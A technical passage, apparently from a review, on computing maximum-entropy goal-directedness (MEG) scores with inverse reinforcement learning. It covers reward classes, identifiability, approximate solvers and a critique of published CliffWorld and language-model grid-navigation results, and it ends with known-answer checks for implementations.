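The published g_θ also lacks the factor β. This changes only the length of the step if β is positive, but reverses its direction if β is negative. Suppose β = −1 and the reward in cell 3 of the corridor is 1. The model enters that cell 0.109 times on average, while a walker who steps right with probability 0.9 enters it 0.81 times. The published gradient raises the reward, so the model enters the cell even less often. Keeping β positive avoids the problem, and excludes no policies if the class contains the negative of every reward.

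To illustrate the search, we give each of the three cells its own adjustable reward. We start the rewards at zero and hold β at 1, so the model initially assigns probability 1/2 to each move.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected entries, walker | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Expected entries, model | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First gradient | −0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The search ends with cells 2 and 3 each worth log 9 ≈ 2.20 more than cell 1. The four action sequences then have weights in the ratio 81 : 9 : 9 : 1, so the model steps right with probability 0.9 every time, as the walker does. The score is 0.736, compared with 0.691 when only cell 3 has a reward.

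If β also started at zero, both gradients would vanish and the search would never move.

### Which rewards to allow

A class of rewards that is too broad makes the score meaningless. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that if rewards can depend on actions, the reward log π(a|s) explains any policy π that gives every action positive probability. At β = 1, the exponentials of these rewards sum to one in each state, so W is zero everywhere and each action's log-probability equals its reward.

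The score is then T log |A| − H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy, so it measures only how predictable the policy is. MacDermott and colleagues likewise warn that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. Their experiments use rewards that depend only on the state.

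T log |A| − H(π) is also an upper bound for any class of rewards, because no model can predict a policy's actions better than the policy itself does. The table compares this bound with the scores of four corridor walkers.

| Walker | Reward in cell 3 only | Any reward for each cell | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right with probability 0.9 | 0.691 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Tosses a coin once, then goes right twice or left twice | 0.144 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
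| Steps right, then tosses a coin | 0.144 | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| Steps right, then left | 0.288 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

The second and third walkers have the same score when the reward is known but different scores when it is fitted. The last walker's score is below the upper bound because the sequences right-left and left-right each enter cell 1 once and cell 2 once, so no reward for entering cells can distinguish them.

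The analyst must also decide how far into the future to look. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, the nearer outcome scores at least as high as the distant one. They show this by assigning each nearer outcome the average utility of the distant outcomes that follow it. This leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged, so the model policies are also unchanged. A system that is goal-directed towards next week's outcomes must also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's, provided that tomorrow's variables capture everything its actions change.

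### Why the search gives only a lower bound

The true score is a maximum over rewards, so the score for any one reward is a lower bound. If the reward is a table with one number per state, the search can get as close to the maximum as we like. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, prove that the expected return minus the initial soft value is concave when the reward is linear in its parameters. A table is linear in its entries, so with β fixed, every local maximum is a global maximum.

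A neural network is not linear in its parameters, so this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the reward in cell 3 is max(0, θ), the output of a common type of network unit, and the search starts at θ = −1. The reward is then zero everywhere and stays zero under small changes in θ, so both gradients are zero and the search stops at once with a score of 0. For the walker who steps right with probability 0.9, θ = 2.55 would give a score of 0.691. A reported score of 0 can therefore mean either that the search failed in this way or that the policy really lacks goal-directedness.

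Milder failures also occur in practice. In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues' neural-network search gave an average score of 34.3 to a policy that scores 37.8 under the environment's own reward. That reward depends only on the state, so a complete search over state rewards would have found a score of at least 37.8.

The reported score is the mean over several random starting points. If the backups are exact, each run gives a valid lower bound on the best achievable score, so the highest result is more informative than the mean. The analyst can also start one search from each reward they already suspect and keep the best score found. If that score is still far below the upper bound, either the search has failed or no reward in the class explains the behavior well. In a small MDP, fitting a table of rewards can show which.

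Fitting to a small number of recorded runs has the opposite effect and makes the score too high. For a single fitted β, the bias was 1/(2n) nats with n runs and a correct model. With p distinguishable parameters, the same large-sample argument gives p/(2n). State rewards on a 4 by 10 grid have up to 39 distinguishable differences, so fitting them to 100 runs could inflate the score by about 0.2 nats. As with β, scoring on runs that weren't used for fitting avoids the overestimate.

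### What behaviour cannot reveal about the reward

Even a perfect fit does not fully determine the reward. Doubling the reward and halving β gives the same model policy, so only their product can be inferred from behaviour.

Another ambiguity comes from potentials. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. For example, with γ = 1 and a potential of 5 in cell 2 alone, the walker gains 5 for entering the cell and loses 5 for leaving it. To prove that the soft-optimal policy stays the same, suppose that the new soft values are V − Φ. Then

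Q_new(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s') − Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s),

V_new(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q_new(s,a)) = V(s) − Φ(s).

The second line confirms the assumption. Q and V fall by the same amount, so the policy exp(β(Q − V)) is unchanged.

With a finite horizon, the potential must be zero after the last decision, because the recursion starts from V_T = 0. Otherwise the agent would prefer runs that end in states with a high potential.

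Kang gives the converse for discounted infinite-horizon problems. If β is fixed and two state-action rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy, the rewards can differ only by a potential term. This is plausible because a reward table has SA entries but a policy has only S(A − 1) free probabilities, and the S potentials account for the difference.

State-only rewards are often less ambiguous. Kang's condition for identifying them up to a constant is that only a constant potential Φ makes Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] the same for every action. The corridor satisfies this condition. The two actions lead from cell 1 to cells 1 and 2, so those cells must have equal potentials, and from cell 2 to cells 1 and 3, so those must be equal too. The condition fails if the state also includes whether it is day or night and the two alternate whatever the agent does. A bonus for every night would then not affect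 behaviour.

Neither ambiguity affects the score, because equivalent rewards give the same model policy and therefore the same likelihood. They can still slow the search. Suppose the rewards are stored in a table, and we reduce β from 1 to 0.1 and make every reward ten times larger. The policy is the same, but a gradient step on the rewards now changes it only a hundredth as much, while a gradient step on β changes it a hundred times as much, so one step size can't suit both. Fixing β at 1 solves this if the reward class contains every multiple of its rewards.

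Potentials make the likelihood flat in some directions, so Newton's method would have to divide by a curvature of zero. Economists often remove these directions by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. A small penalty on large rewards also works, but the final score should exclude the penalty.

### Avoiding a full solution at every reward step

Each update to the reward changes the soft values, so the basic algorithm has to solve for them again. At γ = 0.99 and β = 1, one solution takes about 1,830 sweeps in the worst case, so a fit with 2,000 reward updates could need about 3.7 million sweeps.

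Several methods avoid most of this work. An analyst can use any of them to find a promising reward, then fit β to that reward with exact backups. The result is a valid lower bound on the score, even if the search used approximate likelihoods.

#### Warm starts

The simplest way to reduce computation is to start each solution from the previous values of W, as when trying several values of β. If a reward step changes βr by amounts that differ by at most 0.01 between state-action pairs, reaching an error of 10⁻⁶ at γ = 0.99 again takes at most about 1,375 sweeps. Early in the search, an error of 0.001 may be acceptable, which takes at most about 690 sweeps.

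Warm starts still give the exact likelihood, up to the chosen tolerance. They don't help with a finite horizon, because one backward pass of T sweeps is already exact.

#### One policy step per reward step

Zeng and colleagues replace the full solution with one step of soft policy iteration. Each round evaluates the current policy under the current reward, applies a softmax to the resulting action values to get a new policy, and then takes one gradient step on the reward. They estimate the gradient from one recorded run and one run of the new policy.

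The model policy is therefore always slightly out of date. With exact evaluation, each policy step multiplies the error in the action values by at most γ, while each reward step adds an error proportional to the step's size. If the reward steps are small enough, the total error can stay small.

Zeng and colleagues prove that, with a step size proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average of the largest error in any log-probability and the average squared length of the gradient both shrink at a rate of 1/√K. Reducing these averages tenfold can thus take a hundred times as many rounds. Errors in evaluating the policy add to both averages.

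The guarantee assumes discounting and a reward that varies smoothly with its parameters. This excludes rewards such as max(0, θ), which has a kink at θ = 0. For nonlinear rewards, the guarantee ensures only that the fit reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, which may not be the best fit. For linear rewards, concavity makes such a point a global maximum.

In tests on simulated robots with five demonstrations per task, the method's hopping robot earned a return of 3,290, compared with 3,531 for the demonstrator and 103 for direct imitation by supervised learning. Another test used a reward learned from a four-legged robot to train a disabled version of it, which earned 188. Training on the true reward gave 320, and the best competing method gave 156. These results show that the learned rewards are useful, but they don't measure likelihood. The proof bounds the error in every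 log-probability, and therefore in the likelihood, but a likelihood score should still come from a full solution for the final reward.

#### Values from the observed policy

The conditional choice probability (CCP) method, a shortcut from economics, uses the soft values of the observed policy instead of the optimal soft values. If the observed policy is soft-optimal for the reward, a softmax over these values returns that policy, so the shortcut is exact. Otherwise the softmax gives a policy outside the maximum-entropy family, and its score can be too high.

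For example, when the walker steps right with probability 0.9 and only cell 3 has a reward, CCP assumes that a first step right is followed by another with probability 0.9, whatever β is. Its best score is 0.698, above the exact 0.691, so the CCP score is not a lower bound on the exact one. The nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL) method, which repeats the calculation from the fitted policy, gives 0.691 in its second round. In Sanghvi and colleagues' experiments, the policy stopped changing after the third round.

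With plenty of demonstrations, the two shortcuts predicted the demonstrator about as well as the exact method. On Mountain Car, this took around 400 recorded runs.

With few demonstrations, the results depended on the task. In Obstacleworld, a grid where three features describe every state, the exact method did well and the shortcuts did poorly. The exact method uses the data only to estimate how often the demonstrator encounters each feature, and a few demonstrations can be enough for that. CCP and NPL also need the demonstrator's action probabilities in states that the demonstrations may never visit. An analyst who has the policy itself can read these probabilities from it.

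#### Classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* removes soft values from the search for a reward. Its method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to predict the action in each state, which gives an estimate of log π(a|s). This estimate is itself a reward that explains the policy. GenPQR then finds the potential that makes the reward satisfy a chosen rule, such as a reward of zero for doing nothing. The potential comes from a linear equation for the value of a fixed reference policy, and a few rounds of ordinary regression can approximately solve that equation.

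For the walker who steps right with probability 0.9, if the rule sets the reward for stepping left to zero, the reward for stepping right is log 9 in every cell.

In simulations with 40 actions, GenPQR's mean squared error in the reward stayed below 0.5, while the error of an earlier method, DeepPQR, rose above 4. DeepPQR estimates its values only from transitions in which the agent takes one reference action, and these become rarer as the number of actions grows. GenPQR's error bound worsens when the policy is nearly deterministic, because the logarithm of a very small probability is hard to estimate.

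GenPQR returns its classifier's likelihood, which the regression step leaves unchanged, rather than the likelihood that MEG needs. With an accurate classifier, the resulting score is the upper bound T log |A| − H(π), whatever goal the system is pursuing. The method no longer works if the reward can depend only on states, because there may be no potential that removes the reward's dependence on actions. On the 4 by 10 grid with four actions, a state-only reward has 39 differences to adjust, while a stationary policy has 120 free probabilities. No state-only reward exactly reproduces most of these policies, so finding the one that fits best still requires a search with soft backups.

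## What scores have been computed, and how can an implementation be checked?

The main published MEG scores come from two small experiments that MacDermott and colleagues ran on a laptop. Both use CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right corner, and the top-row squares between them are a cliff. At each move, wind pushes the agent up one extra square with probability 0.3. The agent earns 10 for each step in the goal, −10 for each step on the cliff and −1 for each step elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues scored every policy both for this known reward and for an unknown reward, found using a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

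The paper gives the horizon and step sizes only in its code, but its highest score, 37.8, implies a horizon of at least 29 decisions. With four actions, each decision adds at most log 4 = 1.386 to a score, and the last one adds nothing because the rewards are assigned to states.

The horizon is probably longer than that. If moves into the outer wall have no effect, then moving up and moving right both keep the agent in the goal corner, and each decision there adds only log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. An optimal agent needs about 12 decisions to reach the corner, which contribute 16.6 in total, and about 31 more decisions in the corner would bring the total to 37.8. The horizon would then be in the low forties, or higher if the fit of β stopped early.

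The only guide to step sizes is the imitation library, which MacDermott and colleagues adapted. By default, it uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each parameter, with a step size of 0.01 and at most 1,000 updates.

### Larger goals

In one experiment, the goal extends k squares along the top row and k squares down the last column, and the policy is optimal for that goal. Each unknown-reward score is a mean over several random starting points.

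| k | Known reward | Unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The large fall in the score from k = 1 to k = 2 is expected mathematically. With k = 2, the goal has three squares, and the agent can move among them without losing any reward. The most random policy that stays inside the goal has an entropy of about 1.14 nats per decision, so each decision there adds about 0.25 to the score instead of 0.69. Over 30 decisions, the difference is about 13 nats, which is most of the observed fall of 16.4.

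The rise from k = 3 to k = 4 is harder to explain. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the falling scores as a sign that success is weaker evidence when more policies do well, but enlarging a goal can also reduce the number of optimal policies. If two equally long routes lead to a goal and we add a goal square to one of them, only that route remains optimal, so in a deterministic task the score rises by log 2. Something similar could happen in CliffWorld, where a policy that was fast enough for k = 3 may be too slow for k = 4.

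The optimiser could also be the cause, because gradient ascent stops slightly below an optimal policy's exact score, by an amount that depends on the rewards. The exact calculation for infinite β would show which explanation is right.

At k = 1, the unknown-reward mean is below the known-reward score, even though the network could represent the known reward. The search must therefore have failed to find that reward in at least some runs. The spread of 2.6 is about five times as large as in the other rows, which suggests that some starting points led to much worse scores than others.

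For larger goals, the unknown-reward score stays high because the optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares. Maps of where the agent spends its time show that it goes to the same part of the goal for k = 4 as for k = 1. A reward for those squares alone predicts this behaviour better than the reward the policy was optimised for.

### Random moves

In the other experiment, the policy moves at random with probability ε and otherwise takes an optimal action. The last column of the table is log 4 minus the policy's entropy per decision, assuming random moves are uniform over the four actions. No reward can give a higher score per decision.

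| ε | Known reward | Unknown reward | Upper bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 | 0.01 |

As expected, scores fall as a policy becomes more random. But the first score, 2.4, is surprisingly low given that an optimal policy scores 37.8 for the same reward. It is not obvious that a 10% chance of a random move can account for the difference.

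We can estimate the correct score from the expected return. In the goal corner, the agent loses nothing by moving up or right. It loses 20 by moving left, because it spends a step on the cliff instead of in the goal. It loses 7.7 on average by moving down, because it loses 11 unless the wind blows it back. A random move therefore loses 6.9 on average, so a policy with ε = 0.1 loses about 0.7 per step in the corner. On the way there, the policy loses about twice as much per step to mistakes. In total, it loses about 40 from an optimal return of about 270.

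At β = 0.2, the lost return reduces the log-likelihood by 0.2 × 40 = 8 nats, and the model agent's own randomness reduces it by roughly another 4, leaving a score of about 25. Since any single β gives a lower bound, the published 2.4 is too low by a factor of about ten, unless the two experiments used different settings.

Stopping the search for β far too early could explain this, and so could a scaling error. Multiplying the known-reward scores by ten gives 24, 15, 9.5, 5.0 and 2.0 for the first five rows, all slightly below the unknown-reward scores, as we would expect if the searches worked well. We can't tell from the published table which explanation is right, but rerunning the fit from several starting values of β could settle it.

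The small rise in the known-reward column between ε = 0.8 and ε = 0.9 may be genuine. The score depends only on expected return, so it is zero for any policy that earns as much as a uniformly random one. A fully random agent spends much of its time near the safe starting corner, while a slightly less random one may leave that corner, land on the cliff and earn less. If the return falls below the random agent's near ε = 0.8, the score would fall to zero there, rise slightly, and return to zero at ε = 1.

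The last scores in the unknown-reward column look more like a failure of the search. From ε = 0.6 to 0.7, the upper bound falls by less than half, but the score falls by a factor of ten. From 0.7 to 0.9, the bound falls by a factor of eight, but the score hardly changes.

### Scores for language-model agents

More recent studies of language models measure goal-directedness in other ways, and MEG scores for these models don't seem to have been published. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on navigating grids. The model sees the whole grid as text and chooses one move at a time. Arghal and colleagues compare its moves with those of an optimal policy instead of fitting β.

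The experiments covered five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid. A run ends at the goal or after 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. The tables give the percentage of moves that were optimal, first by grid size and then by wall density, where 0 is an open grid and 1 is a maze without loops.

| Grid size | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
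|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves (%) | 97.3 | 95.2 | 84.1 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves (%) | 100.0 | 94.5 | 88.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 66.6 |

Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. The model also succeeded in every run of a task where it had to fetch a key to open a door. When the door was removed, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Fitting an unknown reward might reveal this tendency as a small reward for the key, whereas accuracy only counts the moves as wrong.

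Accuracy is simpler to compute than MEG, but it counts all mistakes equally and has no fixed value for random behaviour, because some squares have two optimal moves. In the mazes without loops, each square has exactly one optimal move. If the model's mistakes there were spread evenly over the other three moves, an accuracy of 66.6% would correspond to a log-likelihood 0.38 nats per decision above chance, out of a possible 1.39, under a model agent with constant accuracy. A MEG score would also depend on how bad each mistake is.

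A low score can reflect poor ability instead of a weak goal. Arghal and colleagues addressed this by training a classifier to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by using its capabilities fully. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1, so an agent that fully uses its capabilities can score 1 on a task it often fails, whereas MEG would give it a lower score for failing.

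Arghal and colleagues estimate a reasoning model's action probabilities by counting its moves over repeated runs. They avoid the probabilities that the model assigns to its final answer, because these approach 1 once it has finished reasoning. An analyst who computed MEG from them would make the policy look almost deterministic and overestimate the upper bound on its score.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the soft backup in a follow-up study, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They fitted a softmax with β = 1 to 3,194 moves by the same model on a grid with a key and a door. The softmax is taken over the values of the squares that the moves lead to, and each value is a linear function of the model's activations. On held-out data, the fit correctly predicted 29.2% of moves using activations from before the model's reasoning and 45.2% using activations from after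 it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

In a deterministic grid, a stationary soft-optimal policy for state rewards has this form, with βr(s') + γW(s') as the value of the next state s'. But Okcu and colleagues don't require their values to satisfy a Bellman equation, so the values need not correspond to any simple reward. Fixing β at 1 doesn't restrict the fit, as in other fits of an unknown reward.

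### Checks with known answers

The doubts about the CliffWorld tables show why an implementation needs tests with known answers. The following checks take almost no computing time and, unless stated otherwise, use the three-cell corridor with two decisions, a start in cell 1, and γ = 1.

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| List all four action sequences at β = 1 and add up exp(return) | e + 3 = 5.718, so W = 1.744 |
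| Make the first step right fail with probability 0.2, at β = 1 | W = 1.665; first step right has probability 0.622 |
| Run RiskyPath at β = 1 | The shortcut has probability of about 10⁻²², not 1/3 |
| Score a uniformly random policy | 0, at β = 0 |
| Score a policy that always steps right | Approaches 1.386 = 2 log 2 |
| Score the soft-optimal policy for β = 2 | 0.468, with a fitted β of 2 |
| Multiply every reward by 10 | Same score; β is a tenth as large |
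| Multiply every reward by −1 | Same score; β changes sign |
| Add 1 to every reward | Same score and β |
| Give the same reward for every action in every state | Every policy scores 0 |
| Compute (W at β = 1.001 − W at β = 0.999)/0.002 | 0.475, equal to the model's expected return |

If the random policy scores below zero, or adding a constant changes the score, the code probably ends episodes early. If only the RiskyPath check fails, the code is averaging inside the exponential. The corridor with the slippery first step would also reveal this error, but the faulty code gives a probability of 0.628 there, which would pass under a loose tolerance.

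Repeating the enumeration on small random MDPs can reveal errors that don't show up in a symmetrical corridor. With deterministic transitions, two actions and ten decisions, there are only 1,024 action sequences to list.

The upper bound T log |A| − H(π) is useful for larger problems where the exact score is unknown. The walker who steps right with probability 0.9 should score 0.691 for the known reward, below its bound of 0.736. A score above the bound means the code has an error or the score was estimated from too few runs.

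#### A mismatch that finite differences reveal

The slope check in the last row of the table is the most useful test of the gradient. For example, it can catch a mismatch in the imitation library. The library's backup sums rewards over T states, one for each decision, but its occupancy function counts T + 1 states, including the one the agent reaches after its last decision. Multiplying those occupancies by the reward therefore does not give the derivative of the backup's soft value.

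This library assigns rewards to states, so the corridor needs a third decision. At β = 1, the slope of the soft value is still 0.475. The occupancy function returns 0.800 visits to cell 3 because it also counts the chance that the agent is there after its third decision.

This could prevent a fit from converging. By the library's count, the walker who steps right with probability 0.9 visits cell 3 an average of 1.62 times. The model agent can't exceed 1.5 at any β, because its last decision earns nothing in the backup and is therefore made uniformly at random. Gradient ascent would increase β forever, although the correct value is 2.55. The extra state matters much less in a task with forty decisions. Leaving the final state out of both occupancies fixes the problem, as does computing the expected return with the backward recursion.

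The imitation library's tutorial, *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't expose the mismatch. Its demonstrator is soft-optimal, so it also makes its last decision at random, and the extra state affects the demonstrator and the learned policy in the same way.

#### Checking a search for an unknown reward

The tutorial is still a good test of the search for a reward. It uses a 4 by 7 version of CliffWorld with 40 decisions, and a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The table shows the mean return of the policies learned from the demonstrator's exact occupancies, and how much their occupancies differed from the demonstrator's after 750 updates.

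| | Mean return | Largest difference in visits to any state |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 325.1 | |
| Network with 256 hidden units | 324.8 | 0.047 |
| Linear reward | 115.9 | 12.9 |

The learned reward looks quite different from the true one. It is almost as high on the squares below the goal as on the goal, because the wind will soon carry the agent up. So a reward that differs from the true one doesn't mean the code is wrong. The occupancies are a better test, and the likelihood is better still if the aim is to compute a MEG score.

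When ten recorded runs replaced the exact occupancies, the largest difference stayed near 0.51 from update 250 to update 750, while the size of the network's weights grew from 20 to 51. This is probably because the wind in those runs was not quite average. No policy can reproduce that chance deviation, so the search keeps increasing the rewards without matching the data. An analyst who sees the weights growing while the fit does not improve should stop the search or add a small penalty on large rewards.

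#### Approximate gradients in older code

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) reports a more widespread problem in code for the original maximum entropy method of 2008. Learning a reward with that method requires the probability that the agent is in each state at each step. The published algorithms of 2008 and 2010 compute these probabilities only approximately when transitions are random, as Ziebart confirmed to Snoswell and colleagues. Most implementations available online had copied the approximation, so their gradients were slightly wrong. In the paper's experiments, exact gradients led to better rewards.

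Their exact algorithm uses a forward pass to add up the weight of all paths that lead to a state and a backward pass to add up the weight of all paths that continue from it. The product gives the probability of passing through that state. They illustrate the algorithm on a chain of four states with one action, where the total weight has only four terms and is easy to check by hand. With runs of different lengths, the computation would grow with the square of the longest run's length. They pad shorter runs with an extra state, which makes the growth linear and leaves the path probabilities unchanged.

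This algorithm is unsuitable for computing MEG as it stands, because the 2008 method uses the model that takes the shortcut in RiskyPath. An implementation with exact gradients for that model would pass the finite-difference check but still compute the wrong likelihood whenever transitions are random, so implementations also need to pass the RiskyPath check.
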